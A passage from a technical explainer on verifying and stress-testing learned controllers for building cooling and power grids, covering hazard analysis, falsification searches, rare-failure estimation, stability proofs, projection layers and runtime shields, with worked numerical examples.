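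*A Safe and Data-efficient Model-based Reinforcement Learning System for HVAC Control* (Ding, An and colleagues, 2024) presents CLUE, a controller built on this idea. CLUE generates many possible plans and rejects those whose first command has a very uncertain outcome. If none remains, a default controller takes over. The team used data from other buildings to choose starting values for settings such as the length scale, and historical data to choose the uncertainty threshold. In a simulated five-zone office in three cities, CLUE needed seven days of training data instead of hundreds. It had 12.07 per cent fewer comfort violations on average than earlier controllers of its type, with similar energy use. This shows that fallback can improve average comfort, but it does not prove that the threshold would detect a heat wave.

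A detector that examines only inputs will also miss a change in the building, such as an open window. The software has to compare predicted and measured temperatures to catch it. In the example zone, at 26 °C indoors and 35 °C outdoors, doubling the heat loss coefficient lets in another 2.25 kW and warms the room by about one extra degree in an hour.

Even a perfect detector ensures only that the fallback controller takes over, and the building's normal rules may be a poor fallback. If they keep the room at 26 °C until the heat arrives, staff have 2.6 hours at 42 °C outside before the room passes 28 °C, compared with 6.8 hours after pre-cooling. The fallback for hot weather should therefore include pre-cooling and a load priority list. The detector should check the forecast as well as current measurements, so that the fallback can start cooling the night before.

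## Searching for failures and estimating how often they occur

Closed-loop proofs and runtime filters depend on the thermometer being accurate, commands reaching the equipment, and the forecast being up to date. If one of these assumptions is wrong, a controller with a correct proof can still fail in a real building. Failure analysis looks for wrong assumptions, first by reasoning about the whole closed loop and then by searching through simulations. Estimating how often the remaining failures occur is a separate problem.

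### Hazard analysis of the whole loop

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a team examines a system one component at a time. For each sensor, valve and network link, the team lists the ways it can fail, the effect on the plant and how anyone would notice. This works well for identifying the effects of broken parts, but it can miss problems that arise when every part works as designed.

The Indiana house had two such problems. The controller measured the temperature of the air returning to the heat pump, but the thermostat used its own sensor elsewhere, so the thermostat often stopped the heating earlier than the controller had planned. Mulayim and colleagues also received two complaints of discomfort when the house was at 18 °C, the temperature the occupants had said they preferred at that hour, so the specification was wrong even though nothing had broken.

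System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the harm instead of the components. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, adapt it to learned policies. The standard method has five steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, with every command and every measurement that comes back.
3. List the unsafe control actions, meaning commands that would be dangerous in a particular situation.
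4. Work out how each one could come about.
5. Turn the results into safety requirements.

Senczyszyn and colleagues divide the controller's task into phases, because engineers can't divide a neural network into modules and study each one. They test the policy in each phase with noisy sensors, delays and outside disturbances. For a cooling controller, the phases could be pre-cooling, the occupied afternoon and the night.

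*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) lists four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. In the example zone, they could look like this:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Not provided when needed | The room is at 27.9 °C and the policy commands no cooling |
| Provided in the wrong situation | The compressor starts when refrigerant pressure is already near its limit, and the safety switch trips |
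| Too early or too late | Pre-cooling starts at noon, when the heat has already arrived |
| Too long or too short | The compressor stops at 27.3 °C and cannot restart for 30 minutes |

### Five failures of a cooling controller

The fourth step of STPA looks for causes. Five of them deserve a check in any building with learned cooling control:

| Failure | How it shows | What catches it | What remains |
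|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck thermometer | The reading stays flat when it should change | A second thermometer | Both thermometers may be wrong in the same way |
| Delayed or lost command | The equipment's setting differs from the command | Reading the setting back, and a local timer that starts the cooling | The room warms until the timer acts |
| Frozen forecast | The time stamp is old, or the forecast disagrees with the outdoor thermometer | A rule that pre-cools when the forecast is out of date | A new forecast can also be wrong |
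| Wrong occupancy | Carbon dioxide rises in a zone marked as empty | A temperature limit that applies at all hours | More people may be present than the envelope allows |
| Reward that favours switching off | Energy use is low and rooms are warm | A runtime filter | The filter is the only protection |

A stuck thermometer can make both the policy and the filter fail. If the reading sticks at 26 °C when it is 35 °C outdoors, the example policy commands no cooling and the room passes 28 °C after 48 minutes. The filter allows this because it uses the same reading. However, the filter's model predicts a rise of about 0.7 °C in the first 15 minutes, so software that compares predictions with measurements can detect the fault quickly.

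The fault is harder to detect if the thermometer sticks at 27.2 °C, where the policy's cooling balances the incoming heat. The model then predicts a constant temperature, which matches the stuck reading. If ten more people come in and add 1 kW of heat, the room passes 28 °C after 1.7 hours, but the reading doesn't change.

Software can estimate what a faulty sensor should read from the healthy ones, but Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues note that this requires redundant sensors. The prediction model in *Indoor thermal comfort management* (2025) could reliably detect a degraded sensor only when the noise exceeded ±2.0 °C. Range checks can also miss a faulty sensor. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) uses five checks to protect a temperature forecaster that keeps learning in a hotel. A thermometer stuck at 26 °C would pass the checks for missing and physically implausible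 readings.

Commands can fail to reach the equipment. In the Madrid house, the relays that operate the heating valves sometimes lost their Wi-Fi connection. Manjavacas and colleagues point out that a valve can then keep its old position until the next command, half an hour later. In Indiana, faults in the measurement system or the online connection interrupted the learned controller five times, for about seven days in total. If the controller learns during operation, a lost command also corrupts the training data, which then link what happened next to a command that the equipment never carried out. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat before using such data.

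A forecast frozen at 33 °C would never trigger the pre-cooling rule, so staff would lose the extra hours that pre-cooling provides in a heat wave. Pre-cooling on every day without a current forecast wastes some energy but avoids losing those hours.

A controller can fail because of its reward even when all the equipment works. Ali and colleagues found that with a bonus for using little energy, a policy could learn to keep the cooling valve closed while rooms became very uncomfortable, so they removed the bonus. Their revised reward may still have a related weakness. The comfort penalty stops growing once a room is 2 °C from its target, while the penalty for energy use in air-handling units keeps growing. With a target of 26 °C, a room would receive the same comfort penalty at 29 °C as at 35 °C. In a heat wave, even full cooling may not bring a room back within 2 °C of its target for hours,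 and switching the cooling off then scores better.

Ali and colleagues make this less likely by limiting how far each newly trained policy can move from the current one. They have also run the controller only in shadow mode, in which software logs its commands but doesn't carry them out. An assessor can test for the weakness directly by starting simulations with rooms 3 °C too warm and checking whether the valve opens.

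The weather used in a test also affects which failures it can reveal. In a simulated summer scenario in *Quantifying the Energy Floor* (2026), a policy that always commanded the minimum had no comfort violations and the lowest cost, so a policy that had learned only to switch off would have passed.

### When a sensor error changes the outcome

A wrong sensor reading can change a controller's command without having much effect on the room. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing* (Saad Saoud, 2026) simulated 20 zones for 30 days, with a ventilation decision every 15 minutes. A simple controller increased ventilation when measured carbon dioxide reached 1,000 parts per million. The study compared it with an ideal controller that applied the same rule to the true value.

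The two controllers made different decisions in 2.59 per cent of steps with normal sensor drift and in 7.00 per cent with eight times as much drift. Carbon dioxide, energy use and comfort hardly changed in either case. A filter that took the median of the last three readings raised disagreement under normal drift to 6.31 per cent, because it reacted late when carbon dioxide crossed the threshold. In a further test, none of 48 combinations of controller, drift and missing data exceeded the limits that Saad Saoud had set in advance for a material difference.

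This is weak evidence that sensor faults are harmless. Even the ideal controller left carbon dioxide above the threshold 41 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent without any control, so it provided little protection for a sensor error to reduce. The simulated drift was also as likely to go up as down, and Saad Saoud warns that a constant error in one direction could do more damage. The building and its parameters were invented, and the controller followed a fixed rule instead of a learned policy.

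### Searching for a failure automatically

People can list failures they have thought of, but they easily miss harmful combinations. Falsification uses an optimisation program to look for them. The requirement first has to be in a form that a computer can score, usually signal temporal logic, a language for statements about how measurements change over time. The temperature limit becomes "always (T ≤ 28)". Its score, called robustness, is the smallest margin during the simulation:

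ρ = minimum over time of (28 − T)

A negative score means the room exceeded its limit. For an "eventually" requirement, such as returning below 28 °C at some point within 30 minutes, the score is instead the largest margin in that period.

The search program proposes a day of weather and faults, simulates it, calculates ρ and changes the day to make ρ smaller. To keep the search manageable, it can choose values at a few evenly spaced times and join them with straight lines, as *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024) notes that the program usually needs only the simulation's inputs and outputs, not the plant's equations or the network's weights. The search stops when the program finds a violation or reaches its limit on time or simulations.

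In the example zone at 38 °C outdoors, the search might vary how many consecutive commands get lost when the room starts at 26 °C. The equipment keeps following the last command it received, which was for no cooling:

| Commands lost in a row | Highest room temperature (°C) | ρ (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.4 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 27.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 28.2 | −0.2 |

Losing two commands is a counterexample even though the policy passed its closed-loop proof, because the proof assumed that every command arrived. The search should stay within the operating envelope, because outside it, at 42 °C for example, it would immediately find a violation that no controller could prevent. A search that finds no violations doesn't prove the policy is safe, since it tries only some of the possible days.

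The simulator must also be able to reproduce such faults. *CityLearn v3* (Fonseca, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator for groups of buildings that share energy. It can repeat the same faults in measurements, forecasts, commands and equipment, and it records the requested command separately from the one the equipment carried out.

A counterexample may be so unlikely that it hardly matters. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a search for the most likely path to a failure. It uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary, a second policy that chooses the disturbance at every time step. The adversary receives a reward for causing a failure and for choosing probable disturbances. According to *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the simulator only needs to return how likely each disturbance was and whether a failure occurred. By contrast, the adversary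 in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) received a reward for reducing a grid controller's reward.

The probabilities that the designer gives the adversary determine which failure it finds. Suppose a 42 °C day has a probability of 0.1 per cent and each command has a 1 per cent chance of being lost. If losses are independent, the probability of losing two particular commands in a row is 0.01 per cent, so the adversary would choose the hot day. But Wi-Fi outages tend to last. If one loss makes the next 50 per cent likely, the probability of losing both commands rises to 0.5 per cent, and the adversary would choose the lost commands instead.

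### Estimating the rate of rare failures

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to simulate many random days and count the failures. The rarer the failures, the more days this takes. Iyanda and Arief (2026), in *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations*, calculate that estimating a probability θ to within 10 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 400/θ simulated days, or about four million days for a probability of 1 in 10,000.

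Importance sampling simulates dangerous days more often than they occur and corrects for this with weights:

weight = (probability of the day in reality) / (probability of the day in the sample)

Suppose 2 per cent of days are very hot, and the controller fails on 5 per cent of those and never on other days, so its true failure rate is 0.1 per cent. In 10,000 ordinary random days, an assessor would expect ten failures, and the estimate would typically be off by about a third. If half of the simulated days are hot, the assessor would expect 250 failures, each with a weight of 0.02/0.5, or 0.04. The estimate is again 250 × 0.04 / 10,000 = 0.1 per cent, but its typical error falls to about 6 per cent.

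The method fails if the sample leaves out days on which failures occur. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, therefore draw a share α of the samples from the suspected failure region and the rest from the normal distribution. No weight can then exceed W = 1/(1 − α). They prove that, with confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is at most

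Z + √(2 · V · ln(2/β) / N) + 7 · W · ln(2/β) / (3 · (N − 1))

where Z is the average weighted result, V its variance and N the number of simulations. In the hot-day example, the largest weight is 1.96 and the 95 per cent bound is 0.29 per cent. Ten failures in 10,000 ordinary random days give a lower bound of 0.17 per cent. Importance sampling thus gives the better estimate here but the weaker guarantee, and its guarantee becomes the tighter one only above about 200,000 simulations.

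Dietrich and colleagues also show how to test the assumptions behind a safe set. They took one calculated for a car that brakes at 8 m/s², then simulated a car that brakes at 3 m/s² to estimate how often it would crash. In that test, importance sampling approached the true rate faster than ordinary sampling. An assessor could similarly take a safe set calculated for a 6 kW cooling unit and simulate a worn unit.

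The cross-entropy method can search for failures when nobody knows where they are. It repeatedly keeps the most extreme simulations and adjusts the sampling to produce more like them. *Real-Time Stochastic Assessment of Dynamic N-1 Grid Contingencies* (2025) uses this method for power lines.

Iyanda and Arief take a more cautious approach in their study of power lines that supply charging stations. They train a classifier to predict outages from cheap information, such as the temperature and the demand forecast. If the simulated days happen to include more predicted outages than normal, the method lowers its estimate accordingly. A poor classifier makes this correction less useful but doesn't bias the result. For rare outages, the share of the variance removed approaches

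(share of outages predicted) × (share of predictions that are correct)

The best classifier removed about 60 per cent of the simulations, which would reduce four million to 1.6 million. A classifier that used a single feature removed about a quarter.

### What a clean record proves

An operator may have no failures to count. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

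p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

To show a failure rate below 1 per cent per heat-wave day, an operator needs about 300 heat-wave days without a failure. At five such days a year, that takes 60 building-years. If the controller fails on one day, the operator needs about 475 days in total. A rate of 1 per cent is not very low, since each building could still fail about once every 20 years.

The published evidence falls far short of this. Mulayim and colleagues counted 43 days of earlier field tests of reinforcement learning in homes. Even if these had all been heat-wave days with the same controller and no failures, they would only have shown a failure rate below about 7 per cent. Small simulated tests have the same problem. In one task, Senczyszyn and colleagues flew a simulated drone past an obstacle 20 times at each wind speed. It succeeded 19 times at 4.5 m/s and 11 times at 9 m/s, so they limited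 its use to winds of up to 4.5 m/s. But 19 successes out of 20 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22 per cent.

Sixty buildings in one city can record 300 heat-wave days in a single summer, but these are not independent trials, because the buildings share the same weather and power network, and probably the same forecast and software. Suppose the controller fails in every building when a night stays above 30 °C, which happens once in ten summers. With five heat-wave days a summer, the failure rate is one in 50 heat-wave days, or 2 per cent, twice the limit. If the trials were independent, the chance of recording 300 days without a failure would be 0.2 per cent. In this city it is 90 per cent, because nine summers out of ten contain no such night. The 60 buildings still provide evidence about faults that occur separately in each building, such as stuck thermometers. For failures caused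 by weather, the operator needs data from different heat waves, in other years or distant places.

Counting time steps exaggerates the evidence even more. The simulated year in Morocco had 52,560 ten-minute steps, which would give an upper bound of 3/52,560, or about 0.006 per cent. But a room's temperature barely changes in ten minutes, so each step mostly repeats the one before. If temperature variations fade with the example zone's time constant of eight hours, the year contains roughly as much information about the average temperature as 550 independent readings. It contains much less information about heat waves. Five heat-wave days without a failure give an upper bound of 45 per cent, and if all five belong to one heat wave, they are closer to a single trial, for which the bound is 95 per cent.

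### What simulation can add

Simulation can produce 300 independent heat-wave days within minutes and include faults that would be dangerous to create in an occupied building. The resulting bound applies to the simulator, however. On any day when the real building fails, the simulator either predicts the failure or misses it, so

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + δ

where δ is the probability that the building fails on a day when the simulator predicts no failure. An operator can make the first term very small with more simulations, but this does nothing to reduce δ. Showing that δ is below 1 per cent without further assumptions takes about 300 real heat-wave days on which the simulator missed no failure. Simulation therefore can't replace the 60 building-years.

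A safety margin helps only in part. If the simulated temperature is never more than 0.5 °C too low, the assessor can count every simulated day above 27.5 °C as a failure, which makes δ zero. But someone still has to justify the 0.5 °C bound for heat waves, when the simulator is least likely to be accurate.

Simulator errors can be large enough to change the decision. For the power network of Surabaya, Indonesia, Iyanda and Arief compared their method with planning based on a bell-curve model of electricity demand. The bell curve underestimated extreme demand, so the resulting plan left every line with an outage day every 1.4 to 3.3 years, three to seven times the intended rate of one in ten years.

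Simulator errors about cause and effect are worse. Ali and colleagues first built a simulator from a hotel's operating records. In those records, valves were open when rooms were hot, because the existing controller had opened them to cool the rooms. For some units, the simulator reproduced this association instead of the cooling effect, and for most units the simulated valve had no effect. Running such a simulator more times would not reveal the danger of a closed valve. The team later trained directly on the recorded data instead. Before using any simulator to estimate failure rates, an assessor should check that more cooling makes the simulated room colder. It is also better to test a policy in a different simulator from the one used for training, because the policy may have learned to exploit the first one's errors.

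### Acting on a failure

A failure found in any of these ways should lead to a change in the specification, the operating envelope or the filter. For example, if wrong occupancy data caused the failure, the specification should be changed so that a temperature limit also applies in zones marked as empty.

To deal with the two lost commands, the operator can add to the envelope the condition that no more than one command in a row is lost, since the example policy can tolerate one loss. Someone then has to monitor the connection and treat a second loss in a row as leaving the envelope. Alternatively, the supplier can redesign the filter to allow for two losses, but this would use more energy. At 38 °C outdoors, the filter could then accept a command for no cooling only up to a room temperature of 25.8 °C, instead of 27.3 °C. A timer in the cooling unit that starts full cooling 20 minutes after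 the last command would raise this limit to about 27.1 °C.

After any such change, clean days from before it count towards the 300 only if the supplier can show that the revised controller would have behaved at least as safely on those days. The simulated days on which the team found and fixed the failure can't count, because the team chose the fix to pass them. The operator needs new random days to estimate the revised controller's failure rate. Failures reported after approval should lead to the same review.

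## Applying the checks to power grids

A power grid can leave its limits within a second, whereas the example zone takes more than two hours to overheat on a 42 °C day. One overloaded line can start a blackout across a region. Proofs, filters and failure searches also apply to grids, but they have to cover faster dynamics and the loss of equipment.

### Limits, outages and cascades

Engineers call each connection point on a grid a bus. They usually give voltages "per unit", as a multiple of the nominal value. *Stabilizing Voltage in Power Distribution Networks via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Transformer* (2022) notes that a deviation of 5 per cent is usually allowed, so voltages should stay between 0.95 and 1.05 per unit. A grid has to respect two other kinds of limit as well:

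| Quantity | Typical limit | What happens beyond it | Time scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage at each bus | 0.95 to 1.05 per unit | Equipment disconnects or suffers damage | Milliseconds to minutes |
| Flow on each line and transformer | Its thermal rating | The line overheats and sags, and a relay may disconnect it | Seconds to minutes |
| Frequency of the whole grid | Within a few tenths of a hertz of 50 or 60 Hz | Generators disconnect, and relays cut off customers | Seconds |

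*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) also counts a case as a violation if the power-flow calculation finds no solution. This calculation works out the voltages and flows that result from a given supply and demand. The precaution is sensible because the lack of a solution can mean that the grid has no steady operating point, although the cause may be only numerical.

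Operators of high-voltage grids follow the N-1 rule, under which the grid must stay within its limits after losing any one line, transformer or generator. Suppose three parallel lines, each rated at 100 MW, carry 180 MW between them. If one fails, the other two carry 90 MW each, so the rule holds. With only two lines in service, each also carries 90 MW and nothing is overloaded. But if one of these fails, the last line must carry 180 MW. A relay disconnects it, and the power moves to other routes, which may overload in turn, in a chain of failures called a cascade.

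Under the N-1 rule, a grid must stay within its limits after losing any one component, so the safe set depends on what could fail next as well as on present flows. Two parallel lines rated at 100 MW each can carry 200 MW, but the highest safe total is 100 MW because either line might have to carry it all. The rule matters mainly on the high-voltage grid, which is the part that NERC's standards cover in the United States. Local distribution networks are mostly tree-shaped, so a broken line cuts off the customers beyond it.

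### Stability from the shape of the policy

Solar panels push up the voltage on local lines around midday. The inverters that connect them to the grid can lower it by absorbing reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that moves back and forth without doing any work. But if the inverters react too strongly, the voltage swings between too high and too low.

A designer can rule this out by restricting the form of the policy, so that training can only produce stable controllers. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, move each inverter's reactive power q part of the way towards the policy's output φ(v) at every step:

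q_next = q + ε · (φ(v) − q)

Their proof needs two conditions. The policy must respond to higher voltages with less reactive power, taken over the network as a whole. For any two sets of voltages v and v′, this means

sum over all buses of (φᵢ(v) − φᵢ(v′)) · (vᵢ − vᵢ′) ≤ 0

The step size ε must also be less than 1 and less than

2 / (1 + L² · ‖X‖²)

where L is the policy's Lipschitz constant and ‖X‖ measures how strongly reactive power affects voltages on that network.

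The proof uses a Lyapunov function, which is zero when the system has settled and positive otherwise. If its value falls at every step, the system must approach its settled state. Here the function is a weighted squared distance between the present voltages and the settled ones.

In an example with a single bus, the policy calls for enough reactive power to lower the voltage by 3 per cent for every 1 per cent of excess voltage. L · ‖X‖ is 3, and each step multiplies the distance from the settled voltage by 1 − 4ε. With ε = 0.1, the distance shrinks by 40 per cent per step. With ε = 0.6, the voltage overshoots and each swing is 40 per cent larger than the last, until the inverter reaches its limits. The theorem allows only values of ε below 0.2, although this loop is stable up to 0.5.

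Yuan and colleagues meet the condition on φ by training a neural network whose output is convex, or bowl-shaped, and using its negative slope as the policy. The slope of a convex function never decreases, so the condition holds whatever weights training produces. An individual inverter may respond the wrong way to its own voltage if the others compensate.

The assumptions about the network are more restrictive. It must be tree-shaped, with equal loads on its three phases and a fixed voltage at the substation. Ordinary (active) power must stay constant while the voltages settle, and the proof uses linear equations in place of the true power-flow equations. For the nonlinear network, Yuan and colleagues claim only local stability: voltages settle if they start close enough to the settled state, but they do not say how close. They tested the method on a nonlinear simulation of a campus network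 in San Diego with 49 buses, 13 of which had controlled solar generators.

The proof also has a gap when an inverter reaches its maximum reactive power. Yuan and colleagues cut off the policy's output at that limit but leave the cut-off out of their analysis. Suppose each of two inverters responds to its own voltage deviation plus half of its neighbour's, and the first has reached its limit. If the voltage rises by 0.04 at the first bus and falls by 0.01 at the second, the first inverter can't respond, and the second absorbs more reactive power even though its own voltage fell. The sum in the condition then becomes positive, so the proof no longer covers the loop, though the loop may still be stable. Inverters that respond only to their own voltage don't have this problem, because cutting off a decreasing response never makes it increase.

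A stable voltage can also settle outside its limits. Suppose solar power alone would raise the voltage by 8 per cent. The policy with L · ‖X‖ = 3 reduces this rise to 8/(1 + 3), or 2 per cent. A weaker policy, with L · ‖X‖ = 0.5, reduces it only to 8/(1 + 0.5), or 5.3 per cent. The voltage is just as stable under the weaker policy, but it exceeds the 5 per cent limit. Yuan and colleagues don't include voltage limits as constraints in training, since the inverters may lack the capacity to meet them.

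### Frequency control

Frequency falls when demand exceeds supply, because generators slow down. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (2020) uses a policy that does nothing at the nominal frequency and responds more strongly the further the frequency moves away. For a single generator, the reason this works fits into a few lines. Let ω be the frequency deviation, M the inertia, P the surplus of supply over demand, D the natural damping and u(ω) the power that the controller withdraws:

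M · dω/dt = P − D · ω − u(ω)

If the frequency settles at ω*, then

d/dt (ω − ω*)² = −(2/M) · (ω − ω*) · [D · (ω − ω*) + u(ω) − u(ω*)]

Because u is increasing, everything in the square brackets has the same sign as ω − ω*. The right-hand side is therefore negative until the frequency settles. Losing a power station changes P and ω*, but the same argument applies.

The 2020 paper proves local stability for a whole network over a large set of states. It also shows that reinforcement learning without the restriction can produce unstable controllers. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (2022) applies a similar restriction to controllers that accumulate past deviations. Its proof also requires an assumption about the cost of control at each bus.

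Neither form of stability limits how far the frequency falls before it recovers. In continental Europe, relays start to cut off customers at 49 Hz, so a controller could satisfy the stability condition and still cause a partial blackout. An assessor should also simulate the loss of the largest generator and check the lowest frequency reached.

### Moving commands into the permitted range

A projection layer replaces each command with a nearby one that satisfies the limits, so it works like a runtime filter built into the policy. *SAVER* (2021) adds one to a voltage controller. The layer uses information about the grid to adjust the reactive power that the policy requests so that the voltages stay within a safe set.

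Like other filters, a projection depends on the accuracy of its model. *Curriculum-based Reinforcement Learning for Distribution System Critical Load Restoration* (2022) compared a learned controller with model predictive control that used linear equations. On a detailed simulator, the predictive controller had longer and larger voltage violations because its equations were inaccurate. The learned controller, which had trained on that simulator, had rare and minor violations, but it treated voltage limits only as a penalty.

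*Learning to Pursue AC Optimal Power Flow Solutions with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) proves that voltages and currents stay within a set somewhat larger than the permitted one, by an amount that depends on the errors of the linear equations and the neural network. If the voltage limit is 1.05 per unit and these errors add up to 0.01, the proof guarantees that the voltage won't exceed 1.06. To guarantee 1.05, the designer would have to aim for a limit of 1.04, and the inverters would need enough capacity to meet it.

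The permitted set must also have a suitable shape. Liang, Chen and Low (2024), in *Homeomorphic Projection to Ensure Neural-Network Solution Feasibility for Constrained Optimization*, guarantee a valid result for any set that can be stretched into a ball without tearing. The permitted operating points of an alternating-current grid can form separate pieces, and the guarantee doesn't apply when they do. Kim, Kim and Kim (2025), in *MPA-DNN*, use a projection that enforces limits across several time periods, including limits on how fast generators can change output and how much energy storage units can hold. The projection uses the "DC" approximation of power flow, which treats every voltage as nominal, so it can't guarantee voltage limits.

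If a supplier says a projection layer's largest voltage violation is 0.01 per unit, an operator should ask whether that is the largest value seen in simulations or a proven upper limit, since the two can differ greatly.

### Verifying fast approximations of power flow

Grid operators regularly solve the AC optimal power flow problem, which is to find the cheapest generator settings that meet demand and stay within all limits. A neural network can imitate the solver and produce settings much faster. The usual test averages the network's constraint violations over many cases, as *LUMINA* (2026) does.

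Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, calculate a proven upper limit on the worst case instead. They consider every combination of loads between 60 and 100 per cent of nominal. A verifier can only confirm or reject a particular limit, so they search for the smallest limit that it can confirm:

1. Start with a range of possible worst-case violations, such as 0 to 0.4 per unit.
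2. Ask the verifier whether the violation always stays at or below the midpoint, 0.2.
3. If the verifier proves this, lower the top of the range to 0.2.
4. If it finds a counterexample or runs out of time, raise the bottom of the range.
5. Repeat until the range is narrow or the total time is used up, and report the top.

Suppose the verifier proves that the violation never exceeds 0.2, finds a case where it reaches 0.12, runs out of time trying to prove a limit of 0.16, and then proves a limit of 0.18. The reported limit of 0.18 is valid despite the timeout, but the true worst case could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.18.

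The team also added the verifier's bounds to the training penalty. For networks that predict the voltage at every bus, the results in per unit were:

| Buses in the test grid | Largest voltage violation in 5,000 test cases | Proven upper limit | Proven upper limit without the added penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 3.44 |
| 118 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 1.32 |
| 300 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 2.73 |
| 793 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 53.0 |

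The added penalty made a large difference. A guarantee that violations stay below 53 times the nominal voltage is useless, and the figure mostly reflects how loose the verifier's bounds were. But even 0.35 per unit is seven times the usual tolerance, and Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that it may be too high for wide use. They describe all operating constraints as verified, meaning that they proved a limit on the size of each violation. These networks provably respected every line limit only on the 57-bus grid, and they did not provably respect the voltage limits on any of the four grids.

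The design of the neural network determines what the proof is about. A network that predicts all voltages lets a verifier calculate every line flow, but those voltages don't exactly match the real demand, so the real grid would settle at somewhat different voltages from the ones in the proof. On the 793-bus grid, the match at individual buses was 84.9 per cent for active power and 72.0 per cent for reactive power, and the added penalty had made the match worse.

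Giraud and colleagues also trained networks that predict only generator settings and leave the rest to a conventional power-flow solver. This approach matches demand exactly and is still 40 to 140 times faster than solving the full problem. However, the verifier can't analyze the solver's iterative calculations, so the proof covers generator settings but not the resulting line flows or the voltages at other buses.

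Both designs take only the loads as inputs, so the proof applies to one fixed arrangement of lines. Checking the N-1 rule would require a new calculation for every possible outage. Graph neural networks might avoid this because they can take the lines and their properties as inputs. According to *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026), formal verification of such networks is still limited in scope.

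A proof in a verification competition doesn't establish that a grid would meet its real limits either. Ladner and colleagues include power-flow networks among their verification tasks, with limits on power balance, line flow, generation and voltage. But the task designers adjusted the violation thresholds according to how easily a search found counterexamples.

### Switching lines and substations

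Operators can relieve an overloaded line by switching other lines or rearranging connections in a substation. The number of combinations is huge, so reinforcement learning is an attractive way to choose among them. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) combines a two-level planner with a shield. The planner proposes a switching action, and the shield simulates the next time step. If any line would exceed 98 per cent of its rating, the shield rejects the action and the controller does nothing.

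Malik trained the policies on a small 14-bus grid in the simulator Grid2Op and ran episodes of up to 200 steps. The only actions were to do nothing or to disconnect one line. The stress test forced a line outage in each of 20 episodes. A second test moved the trained policies to a larger grid without retraining, apparently for five episodes:

| Test | Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading | Overrides per episode |
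|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line outage, small grid | Ordinary policy | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| | Ordinary policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| | Two-level planner with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Larger grid | Ordinary policy | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| | Shield without the planner | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| | Planner without the shield | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| | Two-level planner with shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

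The two-level planner did far better than the ordinary policy after an outage. Its shield overrode it only once in every four episodes, so most of the improvement probably came from the planner itself. The results don't include the planner without its shield, which would have settled the question. They also don't include a controller that always does nothing, which is an important comparison when the only alternative is to disconnect a line. 20 episodes without a collapse are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent.

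On the larger grid, the ordinary policy without a shield did almost as well as the full system, so this test provides little evidence that the shield is needed. Malik also describes the grid as having 118 buses and 59 lines, which is inconsistent because connecting 118 buses takes at least 117 lines.

Malik describes safety as an invariant that the shield enforces whatever the policy does. The stress test contradicts this, since the ordinary policy with the shield still reached an average peak of 114 per cent of a line's rating. When an outage has already overloaded a line, doing nothing leaves it overloaded, and there may be no single disconnection that would help. Malik doesn't prove that the shield is recursively feasible, meaning that each action it allows leaves a safe action available at the next step.

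A simulated step within limits proves only that, in this model and with the predicted loads, the action doesn't overload a line at the next step. With the three parallel lines, the check would allow the policy to disconnect one, because the other two would then carry 90 MW each. An outage on either of those would overload the last line. Malik suggests that future work look several steps ahead, particularly to catch overloads that develop slowly.

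An operator could improve the shield by also simulating each proposed action with each line out of service in turn. For 59 lines, this takes up to 59 more simulations per action. These simulations would detect the problem with the parallel lines, but not the fast swings between one steady state and the next. Detecting those swings requires a dynamic simulation.

*LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) also reports an improvement without a guarantee. Its learned switching controller reduced the monthly voltage violation ratio from 0.015–0.043 to below 0.005.

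### Many learned controllers on one network

A controller that passes every test on its own can still fail when others join it. Suppose an inverter targets enough reactive power to correct half of any voltage deviation and moves halfway towards that target at each step. When it acts alone, each step multiplies the distance from the settled voltage by 1 − 0.5 · (1 + 0.5) = 0.25, so the voltage settles quickly. If ten identical inverters share the same bus, they all react to the same deviation, and the factor becomes 1 − 0.5 · (1 + 10 · 0.5) = −2, so each swing is twice as large as the last.

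Each of these ten inverters satisfies the condition that reactive power must fall as voltage rises, but their step size exceeds the limit. Under the theorem of Yuan and colleagues, that limit is about 0.077 for ten inverters. The limit depends on the whole network, so the network company has to recalculate it whenever somebody connects another controller, even a model the company has already approved.

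*Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (2026) argues that correcting each controller's action separately can't keep voltages secure, and takes a more centralized approach. A classifier checks all the proposed actions together and switches to a backup policy if it classifies the combination as unsafe. This works on networks with unequal loads on the three phases, which the theorem excludes, but the classifier can be wrong.

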